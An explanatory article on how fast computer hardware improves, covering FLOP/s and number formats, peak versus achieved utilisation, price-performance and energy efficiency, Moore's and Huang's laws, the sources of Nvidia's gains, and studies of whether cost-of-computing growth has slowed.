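# Computer hardware progress: how fast it continues, why it has slowed, and whether it can sustain AI progress

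## What is measured: operations per second, per dollar and per watt

Computer hardware progress is improvement in how much calculation a machine performs for a given amount of time, money or energy. It has continued for more than half a century, mainly because engineers kept fitting more and smaller transistors (the electronic switches that store data and carry out arithmetic) on a chip. Artificial intelligence (AI) depends heavily on this progress, since companies make today's AI models by running an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialised chips. Several measures of progress slowed after about 2005, although chips built for AI have lately improved faster than general-purpose ones. The apparent size of the slowdown depends a good deal on which unit is used.

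### Operations and number formats

A computer works in small steps, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. One such step on numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. A job takes some total number of FLOP, and the machine's FLOP/s determines how long the job lasts. A teraFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second, a petaFLOP/s is a thousand teraFLOP/s, and an exaFLOP/s is a thousand petaFLOP/s.

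Some operations are harder than others because chips store numbers at different lengths. The FP64 format uses 64 bits (binary digits) per number, enough for about 16 decimal digits of precision. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 and its variant BF16 use 16, and FP4 uses four, enough for only 16 different values. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data traffic. Many scientific simulations give wrong results without the long formats, but AI models work surprisingly well with short ones.

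A chip's rating depends heavily on how many bits each number has. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, rates its current Rubin GPU (graphics processing unit, a type of chip first made for video games) at 33 teraFLOP/s in FP64, 130 in FP32, 4,000 in FP16 and 35,000 in its own four-bit format. The four-bit rating is about a thousand times the 64-bit one. Shorter numbers account for only part of that difference, and the rest comes from Nvidia's choice to give chip area to circuits that multiply large blocks of short numbers. A higher four-bit figure of 50,000 assumes "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip multiplications by zero.

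Rubin's improvement over the H100, Nvidia's datacenter chip from two generations earlier, depends on the number format. Rubin is no faster in FP64, for which Nvidia rates the H100 at 34 teraFLOP/s, and about twice as fast in FP32. The two can't be compared in four-bit arithmetic because the H100 has no rating for it. Someone could therefore quote the specification sheets honestly to argue for either stagnation or a revolution.

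One partial remedy is to multiply peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format, as Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, does in its estimates. Rubin then scores the same in eight-bit arithmetic (17,500 × 8) as in four-bit (35,000 × 4), so doubling operations per second by halving the bits does not raise the score. This method understates progress if developers can train a model just as well with four bits, and is about right if they can't.

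### Peak and achieved performance

The ratings above are peak performance, the most operations per second a chip can perform according to its specification. Real programs achieve less, sometimes far less. LineShine, a Chinese machine that leads the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, has a peak of 2,736 petaFLOP/s. It reached 2,198 petaFLOP/s, or 80% of peak, on Linpack, a test that solves a very large system of linear equations (TOP500, 2026). On a test resembling scientific programs that read data from scattered places in memory, it reached 22 petaFLOP/s, under 1% of peak, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026).

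Most of the difference comes from memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second. Arithmetic circuits sit idle until their numbers arrive. Rubin's memory supplies 19.2 trillion bytes per second, against a peak of 35,000 trillion four-bit operations per second, so a program has to perform about 1,800 operations on each byte it fetches to keep the chip busy. Engineers call programs like Linpack, which reuse every number many times, compute-bound. Programs that fetch a number, use it once and go back for the next are memory-bound, and doubling a chip's peak FLOP/s barely speeds them up.

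A modern AI model consists mostly of parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In training, the model processes a vast quantity of text as tokens (words or fragments of words), and a training program adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. Training usually takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) breaks this down into one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, then about four more operations to calculate how each parameter should change. Inference, which is running the finished model to produce answers, needs only the prediction, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

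Training Reflection's recent Beam model used about an eighth of the chips' nominal capacity. According to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the main training phase used 23.8 trillion tokens, with 23.4 billion parameters in use for each token. Six times the product of those numbers is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company ran 6,144 Nvidia GPUs for 21.9 days, and at the peak of 2,250 teraFLOP/s that it assumes for each, they could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. While the run went smoothly, the chips worked at 21% of peak, a ratio that engineers call model FLOPs utilisation. Slow warm-ups after restarts lowered the average to 18%. Only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that the engineers kept, because the job had to recover from interruptions 103 times and the cluster spent 1.7 days on other things.

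A utilisation of 21% is on the low side, since *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming above 40%, but these percentages are hard to compare between projects because the denominator varies. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides the work done in a four-bit run by the chip's sixteen-bit peak, and on that definition utilisation can exceed 100%. The advertised peak is also an imprecise guide to a chip's real speed. In tests for *LLMQ* (2025), one large matrix multiplication, which is about the easiest work for a GPU to run efficiently, reached only three quarters of the advertised peak on Nvidia's L40S and as much as 108% of it on the cheaper 5060Ti.

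Inference tends to use even less of a chip's peak performance. To produce a token for a single user, a chip must read every parameter the model uses from memory, but it performs only two operations with each. With four-bit parameters, that is four operations per byte on a chip that could do 1,800. Processing many requests together raises this number because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. In *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026), a model for speech and sound produced 53 tokens per second on an H100 when it handled requests one after another, at about 0.1% of peak. Software that batched the requests raised this to 5,695 tokens per second, just under 10% of peak, so the roughly hundredfold speed-up required no change in hardware.

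### Dollars and watts

Price-performance is the number of operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys, adjusted for inflation. It can change at a very different rate from speed. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 performs roughly 200 times as many operations per second, weighted by bits, as the company's P100 from 2016, but costs about 5.5 times as much. A dollar therefore buys only about 37 times as much performance.

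Price-performance depends on which costs are counted. Epoch AI counts the purchase price of the chip or its module, not the rest of the server. It prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay and Google's TPUs at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, because Google has mostly kept its chips for its own datacenters and cloud customers. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e had 5.9 times the price-performance of an H100 in late 2025, and Nvidia's GB300 had 2.3 times. Part of the TPU's advantage over Nvidia's chips comes from engineering and part from Nvidia's profit margin. A price war between chip makers would raise measured price-performance even if the chips didn't improve.

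Performance per watt matters because a datacenter has a fixed supply of electricity and has to get rid of the heat. A watt is one joule per second, so FLOP/s per watt is the number of operations per joule. LineShine, the world's fastest supercomputer, draws 42.2 megawatts during its Linpack run, or one watt for every 52 billion FLOP/s. The American machine El Capitan is slower but achieves 61 billion FLOP/s per watt, and Germany's JUPITER achieves 63 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. AI datacenters face the same constraint on a larger scale. Nvidia estimates that a 100-megawatt site can hold about 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling, networking and everything else.

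### Moore's law

The most famous statement about hardware progress is about the number of components on a chip, rather than operations per second, per dollar or per watt. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, was considering how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip. Adding components spreads the cost of the package over more of them, but also makes a defect more likely to ruin the chip, so each component is cheapest at some intermediate number. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) put that number at 50 for the technology of the day and observed that it had roughly doubled every year. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and, if the pace held, 65,000 by 1975. He based this on a line drawn through only five points, covering 1959 to 1964 (Computer History Museum, *1965*).

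The trend held, and ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, analysed what had driven it. The annual doubling implied about a 65,000-fold increase since 1959. He attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips, a factor of about 32 to finer lines, and the remaining factor of roughly 100 to better circuit and device design, which mainly meant wasting less of the chip's surface. He thought that reducing wasted space further could yield at most another factor of four, so he predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. Moore's law now usually refers to this revised version, in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little added cost.

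Three other claims often travel under the same name.

- **Clocks get faster.** A chip's clock sets how many steps each circuit takes per second. Clock speeds did rise as transistors shrank, as long as Dennard scaling (the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power) kept the heat in check. But a chip can hold twice the transistors and tick no faster. LineShine's processors run at 1.55 gigahertz, which would be unimpressive in a laptop. The machine owes its speed to having 13.8 million processor cores.
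- **Transistors get cheaper.** In 1965 Moore did predict that the cost per component would fall to a tenth within five years, but he made that a separate forecast. If a chip has twice the transistors and costs twice as much to make, the count has doubled on schedule and the transistors are no cheaper.
- **Computation gets cheaper.** This is the claim that matters most for AI, and it stands furthest from what Moore wrote. It depends on how many useful operations a designer gets out of each transistor and on the seller's margin, as well as on the transistors themselves. Price-performance can therefore run ahead of the transistor count or fall behind it.

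The popular version of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months, comes from Moore's Intel colleague David House, who was estimating chip performance.

### Growth rates

Writers on hardware state growth in several ways, and the same rate can sound fast or slow depending on which they pick. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, it doubles in log 2 / log *g* years, grows tenfold in log 10 / log *g* years, and grows by a factor of *g*¹⁰ in a decade. The table converts some rates used in discussions of hardware.

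| Stated rate | Factor per year | Doubling time | Tenfold time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold in 4 years | 1.78 | 1.2 years | 4 years | 316 times |
| 49% a year | 1.49 | 1.7 years | 5.8 years | 54 times |
| Doubling in 2 years (Moore, 1975) | 1.41 | 2 years | 6.6 years | 32 times |
| Tenfold in 10 years | 1.26 | 3.0 years | 10 years | 10 times |
| Tenfold in 16 years | 1.15 | 4.8 years | 16 years | 4 times |

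Small differences in yearly growth become very large over a decade. Growth of 26% a year gives a tenfold gain, while 78% a year gives a 316-fold gain. Compounding also makes it risky to extend a short trend. Epoch AI's estimate that the price-performance of newly sold AI chips rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 rests on twelve quarters of sales and has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. If the trend lasted ten years, the low end of that interval would give a 22-fold gain and the high end a 159-fold gain.

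When the rate of improvement declines, performance still rises, but by a smaller factor each year. If price-performance used to grow by 78% a year and now grows by 15%, growth is still exponential, but the doubling time is nearly five years instead of just over one. The yearly gain may even be larger in absolute terms because the base is so much higher. For example, 15% of 1,000 is more than 78% of 100. Growth stops only if the yearly factor falls to 1. If the factor keeps shrinking towards 1, growth is slower than exponential, and if it shrinks quickly enough, performance levels off at a ceiling. A few years of data are seldom enough to distinguish a drop to a lower steady rate from the start of such a flattening, and the two have very different consequences for anyone planning decades ahead.

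Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation developers use to train leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, far above the factor of 1.49 a year for chip price-performance. Better chips alone cannot account for that growth, so we need to ask both how fast hardware still improves and how much AI progress depends on that improvement.

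## How chips have become faster

Engineers have made chips faster by shrinking transistors, building circuits for one kind of arithmetic, using fewer bits for each number, and putting more silicon into each package. Until about 2005, most of the speedup came from smaller transistors, which made almost every program faster without anyone rewriting it. In the AI chips of the past decade, shrinking accounted for a fairly small part of the gain. Most of the rest came from design changes that engineers can make only once or a few times.

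### Smaller transistors

Every time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges a small store of electricity. The power a circuit uses for switching is

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

where capacitance is the charge stored per volt and frequency is the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues worked out how each term changes when a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor by the same proportion. Suppose each length falls to 0.7 of its old value, which is about one generation of progress.

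- Capacitance falls to 0.7, because the area halves but the insulating layer also gets thinner.
- Engineers can cut the voltage to 0.7, which keeps the electric field inside the transistor at its old strength.
- The transistor switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast.

Power per transistor is then 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or roughly half. The transistor's area also roughly halves, to 0.7 × 0.7, so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. Under this pattern, called Dennard scaling, each generation gave designers twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, for no extra power.

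Supply voltage stopped falling around 2005. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. Designers who lower the supply voltage have to lower the threshold too, or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor that is off still leaks a little current, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts multiplies the leakage by ten. Leakage hardly mattered while thresholds were high, but by the early 2000s, lowering the voltage further would have added about as much leakage power as it saved in switching power.

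With the voltage fixed, the formula gives 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1, so power per transistor no longer falls. Each transistor's area still halves, so the heat from each square millimetre doubles every generation. Intel cancelled two processors in 2004 because of this problem, and the clock speeds of general-purpose chips have stayed at roughly 4 to 6 gigahertz since. Even at a constant clock speed, the heat from each square millimetre rises by about 40% a generation if every transistor is switching, so designers leave parts of a chip idle at any given moment.

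Designers used the extra transistors to add cores, which are complete processors side by side on one chip. By the same formula, a core running at 80% of its voltage and 80% of its clock speed uses 0.8² × 0.8, or 51%, of the power, so two such cores can do 1.6 times the work of the original for about the same power. But someone has to split the program between them, and if a tenth of a job has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. This problem mostly doesn't arise in AI, because its main task, multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), consists of a vast number of independent small calculations. A GPU extends the many-core idea to thousands of simple arithmetic units.

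Manufacturers are still shrinking transistors, but each step now brings a smaller improvement. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, measures how much manufacturing contributes by the gain in performance per watt. Between 2012 and 2024 the company moved from a "28-nanometre" process to a "4-nanometre" one, and those names suggest a sevenfold gain. Dally (2026), in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, put the actual gain at threefold, or about 10% a year. The names no longer correspond to any physical length, and the spacing of the chip's metal wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three.

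### Circuits for matrix multiplication

A conventional processor spends most of its energy getting ready to calculate. It has to fetch each instruction from memory, decode it and collect the numbers. According to *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), this preparation takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on a GPU, while multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding a third takes 1.5. General-purpose processors have far more overhead, partly because they guess which instructions will come next and discard the work when they guess wrong. In Dally's example of an Arm processor, a 16-bit addition uses about 0.01% of the energy of the instruction that performs it.

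A tensor core is a circuit that does many calculations with one instruction, so each calculation uses less energy. Nvidia's original version, in the V100 chip of 2017, multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds the result to a third. For each of the 16 numbers in the result, it multiplies the four numbers in a row of one matrix by the four in a column of the other, then adds the four products to a number from the third matrix. One instruction therefore does 64 multiplications and 64 additions. The arithmetic takes 110 picojoules and the preparation still takes 30, so each operation uses about 1.1 picojoules. An instruction that does only one multiplication and one addition uses nearly 16 picojoules per operation.

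The V100 also gives a fairly good measure of how much tensor cores increase speed, because its predecessor from a year earlier, the P100, used essentially the same manufacturing process and the same 16-bit format. Nvidia rated the P100 at 21 trillion operations per second and the V100 at 125 trillion, almost six times as many. Between 2012 and 2015, when Nvidia stayed on one process and had no tensor cores, its chips' speed rose by a factor of only 1.7.

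Nvidia can't repeat this gain. Later tensor cores work on larger matrices, and Dally now estimates instruction overhead at about 11%. Eliminating it would improve efficiency by little more than a tenth.

Designers could specialise further by building a particular AI model's structure into the circuits, but they'd risk making a chip that doesn't suit the next model. Dally's example was DeepSeek's V3, which has an unusual method of attention (the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones) and would have run badly on a chip wired for the older method. He thinks matrix multiplication is worth its own instruction because almost every model uses it, but that hardwiring one form of attention gains very little.

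Another kind of specialisation, from Amazon, looks more promising. It targets the delay in reading memory, which tensor cores did not address. Amazon's new Trainium3SR chip only generates answers, while the ordinary Trainium3 processes the user's prompt. To read the model's parameters faster, Trainium3SR holds them in fast memory built into the chip instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that usually sit beside an AI processor. Amazon claims that the pair can produce up to 2,200 tokens per second with its Ergo model, against a little over 400 for Trainium3 alone, according to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026).

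### Shorter numbers

Multiplying shorter numbers takes much less energy. In long multiplication by hand, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so halving the length of both cuts the number of steps to a quarter. The same holds for bits in a multiplier circuit. In the energy table that Dally uses, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication and addition together take 4.6 picojoules, while an 8-bit integer multiplication followed by a 32-bit integer addition takes 0.3 picojoules, about a fifteenth as much.

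Halving the number of bits in each number usually doubles the operations a chip can do per second (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*), even though it shrinks the multiplier by more than half. One likely reason speed doesn't improve more is that the wires and memory that carry the numbers shrink only in proportion to the numbers' length. Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16) in 2016, 8-bit integers in 2018, FP8 in 2022 and FP4 in 2024.

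Nvidia's FP4 format relies on two tricks to make do with only 16 values.

- **Clipping.** Most of the numbers in a model lie close to zero, with a few far away. If the 16 values have to stretch out to the most distant number, they are too sparse where nearly all the numbers are. Clipping treats the outliers as if they were less extreme and packs the 16 values more tightly. This distorts the outliers but reduces the total error, and Dally estimates that it's worth almost two extra bits.
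- **Scaling in small groups.** Every 16 numbers share a scale factor, which fits the available values to that group instead of a whole layer of the model. The scale factor takes eight bits, so each "four-bit" number really occupies four and a half.

Going from 32 bits to four took three halvings, and only two more remain before a number has a single bit. Each halving usually doubles speed, so those two would make chips only four times faster, even if models could tolerate one-bit arithmetic throughout. Dally points out that some codes store a symbol in less than one bit on average, by giving common symbols very short codes. But such codes mainly save memory and data traffic, and the chip still has to do the arithmetic. Hardwareluxx reports that a method planned for Amazon's next chip, Trainium4, cut the memory needed for a model's record of the conversation so far by about 70% in the company's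 own tests.

Nvidia gets one more doubling from sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero. Dally and a colleague showed in 2015 that developers can set many of a model's smallest parameters to zero without much loss of accuracy. Using this in hardware was much harder, because the zeros fall in irregular places and a chip works best when data arrives in a regular pattern. After several failed designs, Nvidia settled on a rule that at least two of every four neighbouring parameters must be zero. The chip stores only the other two and their positions. Nvidia's chips have supported this since 2020, but only models pruned to fit the rule get the doubling.

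### Larger packages and linked racks

A lithography machine prints a chip by projecting a pattern from a mask, or reticle, onto a silicon wafer. It can expose an area of only about 26 by 33 millimetres at once, so a single piece of silicon (a die) can't be much larger than 850 square millimetres. Nvidia's biggest chips have been close to that limit for years.

Nvidia's Blackwell B200 gets around the limit on die size by joining two dies of nearly the maximum size. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) reports that the connection between them carries 10 terabytes per second, more than the 8 terabytes per second the chip gets from its memory. This is fast enough for software to treat the pair as one GPU. Nvidia had put two dies on one board as early as 2012, but the link between them was slow and programmers had to handle them as two separate processors.

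Dally has admitted that Nvidia "kind of cheated a little bit" by counting two dies as a single chip. The second die doubles performance per GPU, but it also doubles the silicon to manufacture, power and cool. Designers can add a third and fourth die, but each must also be manufactured, powered and cooled, so adding dies is a weak way to improve performance per dollar or per watt.

A large model doesn't fit in the memory of one GPU, so operators spread it over many and have to move intermediate results between them. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack connects 72 Blackwell GPUs so that each can exchange data directly with any other. Engineers packed the GPUs tightly because electrical signals at the speeds of these links fade within a short length of cable. Nvidia also builds adders into the switches that connect the GPUs. When many GPUs need the sum of their results, each sends its numbers to the switch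 and receives the total, which halves the traffic. These features help operators get closer to the rack's peak performance, which is still no more than 72 times that of one GPU.

### Huang's law, factor by factor

In 2020 Nvidia calculated that its chips had become 317 times faster at an important class of AI calculations in under eight years. Journalists named the trend Huang's law after the company's co-founder Jensen Huang, and The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* traces how the name spread. In 2023 Dally compared the K20X of 2012, rated at 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100 of 2022, rated at 4,000 trillion. The H100 was 1,015 times faster, which is almost exactly a doubling every year for ten years. A year later he added the B200, rated at 20,000 trillion.

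He also divided the gain into factors. Since the factors multiply, it's easiest to compare them by counting doublings, which add up.

| Source of the gain | Factor, 2012–2022 | Doublings | Factor, 2012–2024 | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 4.0 | 32 | 5.0 |
| Complex instructions (tensor cores) | 12.5 | 3.6 | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3 | 1.6 |
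| Sparsity | 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Second die | none | none | 2 | 1.0 |
| Product | 1,000 | 10.0 | 4,800 | 12.2 |

In the first decade, Nvidia's chips became 1,000 times faster (16 × 12.5 × 2.5 × 2), which is about ten doublings. Manufacturing made them 2.5 times faster, accounting for only 1.3 of those doublings. Design changes contributed the remaining factor of 400.

Most of the individual factors are reasonably well supported. The factor of 12.5 for complex instructions is close to the fourteenfold energy saving per operation implied by Dally's figures for the first tensor core. The factor of 16 for number formats nearly matches the fifteenfold difference in energy between 32-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. The factor for sparsity is much harder to justify, because it applies only to pruned models. Without it, the decade's gain is about 500-fold.

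The longer breakdown also doesn't match Dally's efficiency figure. He reported that performance rose 5,000-fold while efficiency rose only 1,250-fold, which means that a GPU now draws about four times as much power. Adding a second die doesn't make each operation more efficient, so the other four factors should multiply to about 1,250, but they multiply to 2,400. Dally counts halving the bits from 16 to eight as a factor of four, although it only doubles the H100's rated speed. Counting it as two would bring the product down to 1,200, close to the reported figure. The factors are best read as rounded estimates of where the gain came from.

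The small factor for manufacturing is also a little misleading, because it includes only the improvement in performance per watt. Finer manufacturing made room for the new circuits too. The K20X had about 7 billion transistors, and the H100 has 80 billion. The H100's tensor cores would not have fit on a chip made with the 2012 process, so some of the gain attributed to design came from manufacturing.

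Del Sozzo and colleagues make the more basic objection that Huang's law counts a four-bit operation as equal to a 32-bit one, even though it is less useful. They argue that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Their objection seems right for scientific computing. For AI, it depends on how much accuracy a model loses when it uses numbers with fewer bits, and so far the loss has been very small.

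### Whether new gains will replace the old ones

Chips kept getting faster because engineers kept finding new improvements, though each would have looked like a one-time gain in advance. In 2012, Nvidia was designing its chips for graphics and scientific simulation, and running a neural network on four-bit numbers would have sounded absurd. Someone who listed the known ways to speed up a GPU that year would probably have concluded that progress was about to slow. Moore estimated in 1975 that cleverer layouts could provide only another factor of four, yet chip makers kept doubling their transistor counts for decades.

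Dally mostly takes this view. In 2023 he expected Huang's law to continue, according to *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), Nvidia's own account of his talk. His list of future directions included smaller numbers, better clipping and scaling in small groups, all of which appeared in Blackwell the following year. It didn't include joining two dies, which gave Blackwell another doubling. By 2026 he was somewhat more cautious. He said the easy steps were gone and going beyond FP4 would be harder than going from FP32 to FP16 had been, but he still saw room for "a bunch of doublings".

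This track record is a good reason to expect some surprises, but a weaker reason to expect the same rate of progress. Shorter formats and complex instructions supplied more than seven of the ten doublings between 2012 and 2022, and both are close to limits that engineers can't move very far, because a number needs at least about one bit and overhead can't fall below zero. To keep up that rate, something new would have to contribute as much as those two did together. Dally estimated in 2024 that better sparsity, number formats and data movement could make chips another ten times more efficient, which is 3.3 doublings. Manufacturing at its recent pace would add about 1.3 doublings per decade. Even if engineers achieved all of this within ten years, they'd get fewer than half as many doublings as in the decade to 2022.

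### Chips on sale and announced

Nvidia has stayed with four-bit numbers in its newest chips. Its Blackwell Ultra B300, released in 2025, is rated at 14,000 trillion operations per second with four-bit numbers (FP4) and 4,500 trillion with eight-bit numbers (FP8), without sparsity. The FP4 rate is about three times the FP8 rate because Nvidia added circuits for FP4 alone. It made room for them partly by removing most of the circuits for 64-bit numbers (FP64).

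Rubin, which Nvidia began shipping in volume in the second half of 2026, is rated at 35,000 trillion operations a second in FP4, 2.5 times the B300's rating. It achieves this without a shorter number format, which supports the optimists. Amazon's cloud business, which rents out both generations, reports 2.5 times the performance in inference and nearly twice in training, according to Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent*. Nvidia claims a much larger gain, with Rubin producing ten times as many tokens as Blackwell for the same amount of power (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). Peak arithmetic alone can't explain a tenfold gain. Faster memory, better software and a favourable choice of model and response speed may all have contributed, so buyers may not get that gain on every job.

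Scientists who need FP64 have gained little from any of this. Nvidia has announced a separate Rubin chip for scientific simulation, which it expects to be available in 2028, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). In *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, Shilov (2026) reports a rumour that the company's next rack design for AI, Kyber NVL144, may slip from 2027 to 2028, but Nvidia maintains that its schedule is intact.

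Nvidia's rivals include AMD, Google and several of Nvidia's own largest customers. Amazon, which has announced the most ambitious step, expects Trainium4 to reach its datacenters in the second half of 2027 with ten times the FP4 performance of Trainium3, five times the memory bandwidth and twice the memory. A year earlier, its targets were six times the performance and four times the bandwidth. But Amazon promises only twice the energy efficiency, which implies that each chip will use about five times the power, if the company measured performance and efficiency on the same kind of work.

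## How fast computing has become cheaper, and whether the rate has fallen

A dollar has bought more computation in every decade since the 1940s, but the yearly gain has ranged from a few per cent to about 80%, depending on the period and the kind of chip. General-purpose processors now improve far more slowly per dollar than they did before 2005. AI chips still improve by 40% to 50% per dollar each year when the measure includes the short number formats AI models use, and by about 30% in 32-bit arithmetic.

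### The long record, up to 2001

The economist William Nordhaus compiled the longest series, beginning with people calculating by hand. He measured each machine in standard operations per second, a weighted mix of additions and multiplications. To calculate cost, he assumed that an owner pays 10% interest, loses 10% of the machine's value each year and uses it for 2,000 hours a year. *The Progress of Computing* (2001) estimated a gain of perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War. From 1940 to 2001 growth averaged 55% a year, which compounds to a gain of about 400 billion-fold. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) estimated that performance had improved between 1.7 trillion-fold and 76 trillion-fold since manual calculation, depending on the standard.

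Growth varied widely around the 55% average. In Nordhaus's figures, it was below 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% a year after 1980, according to *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. AI Impacts also describes work by the Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who found a similar dip and recovery using a different collection of prices. Computing had therefore already gone through one slow spell of a decade or more and then grown faster than before, so anyone who extended the 1970s trend would have badly underestimated growth in the 1990s.

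### The slowdown that AI Impacts reported

AI Impacts compared four long-run datasets in 2015 and concluded that computation per dollar had probably grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter century, or 78% a year. Forecasters often used that rate to estimate when the hardware for a human-level AI would become affordable. Grace (2017), writing for AI Impacts, tentatively concluded that the rate no longer held. On her figures, growth had slowed to tenfold about every twelve years.

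The full investigation by AI Impacts (2017) used two sets of prices for GPUs, which were then the cheapest hardware per operation. The first set combined launch prices with peak FP32 performance, both taken from Wikipedia's lists of Nvidia and AMD chips. The best performance per dollar had risen tenfold in ten years by a generous estimate and about threefold in eight years by a conservative one, so AI Impacts gave a range of 10 to 16 years for a tenfold gain. The second set came from PassMark, a company that collects benchmark results, whose archived pages listed the best-value GPUs at various dates. After excluding the few cheapest entries, which looked like errors, AI Impacts found that performance per dollar doubled every 3.7 years.

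Grace acknowledged that the data were bad. Sources contradicted each other, and the "same" benchmark gave different results at different times. The researchers tended to look for errors when a result seemed unbelievable, so any remaining mistakes probably made the results look believable.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the old rate came mostly from general-purpose processors, measured in instructions per second, while the new one came from GPUs, measured in FP32. AI Impacts saw no slowing within the years 2011 to 2017, and the slowdown appears only where one measure replaces the other. Grace also noticed that many of the new prices were much lower than the old trend predicted, and suggested that there might have been faster growth in between that neither series recorded. A buyer who switched from a general-purpose processor to a GPU could have made a large one-time gain that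 neither growth rate includes.

### General-purpose processors since 2000

A better test uses the same measure throughout and checks whether the trend changes. Coyle and Hampton (2023) did this for general-purpose processors (CPUs) in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, using scores from SPEC, an industry body whose benchmarks run real programs. SPEC's "speed" scores measure how quickly a machine finishes one task, and its "rate" scores measure how many tasks it finishes in a given time, so rate scores give more credit for extra cores. Coyle and Hampton matched the scores to inflation-adjusted chip prices and fitted a trend whose slope could change in 2005 and again in 2015.

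Coyle and Hampton's tables state growth in base-ten logarithms, which makes the rates look smaller than they are. Converted to percentages, the average of their four benchmarks rose 57% a year per dollar from 2000 to 2005, 23% a year from 2005 to 2015, and 3% a year from 2015 to 2022. The rate scores did best, but their growth still fell from about 80% a year to just under 30% and then to between 10% and 12%. The speed score for floating-point programs fell about 13% a year per dollar after 2015. They suggest that demand for processors suited to such programs, along with shortages after 2020, may have raised prices.

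The paper's abstract dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s "but not earlier", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The largest drop came after 2005, when yearly growth more than halved. The abstract refers to a broader measure that includes GPUs and cloud computing, but adding GPUs doesn't remove the drop. Since nobody knows how much computing people did on each kind of chip, Coyle and Hampton tried three sets of weights, and all three resulting indices grew by 55% to 57% a year before 2005 and by 23% to 26% a year in the following decade.

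Whether computing as a whole slowed again after 2015 depends mainly on how quickly users moved their work to GPUs. If GPUs did only 5% of computing by 2022, the combined index grew about 4% a year. If they did half, it grew about 21% a year, nearly as fast as in the decade before. Users who couldn't move their work to GPUs saw very slow progress.

### GPUs since 2006

Epoch AI published a larger study of GPUs in 2022, covering 470 models that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. It found that FP32 operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), a growth rate of about 33% a year. This is about one and a half times the rate AI Impacts had reported, but slower than Moore's law.

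Epoch AI found different rates for two subsets of the GPUs. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years, or grew 40% a year, among 26 models that researchers had used for machine learning. Among the 57 models that offered the best value in the month they came out, it doubled every 2.95 years, or grew 26% a year. The faster trend for machine-learning GPUs may reflect laboratories spending more over time and moving from middling GPUs to the best ones, rather than better engineering. The sample of 26 is also small, so the true doubling time could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.1 years.

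Epoch AI fitted a single straight trend to 15 years of data, so it could not have detected a slowdown during that period. Coyle and Hampton reanalysed the same 470 GPUs, allowing the trend's slope to change in 2015. Performance per dollar rose 39% a year before 2015 and 21% a year afterwards, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. So gains in GPU performance per dollar slowed too, at least for FP32 calculations.

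But 32-bit (FP32) performance is a poor measure of the chips AI companies bought after 2015, because Nvidia was devoting more and more of each chip to 16-bit arithmetic and tensor cores. FP32 ratings that leave out these circuits miss most of the improvement.

In the most detailed recent study, Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT collected specifications for 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs from 2007 to 2025. Peak FP16 performance rose about 62% a year and FP32 performance 51%. Memory capacity and bandwidth each rose about 23% a year, rated power 5%, and launch prices 15%.

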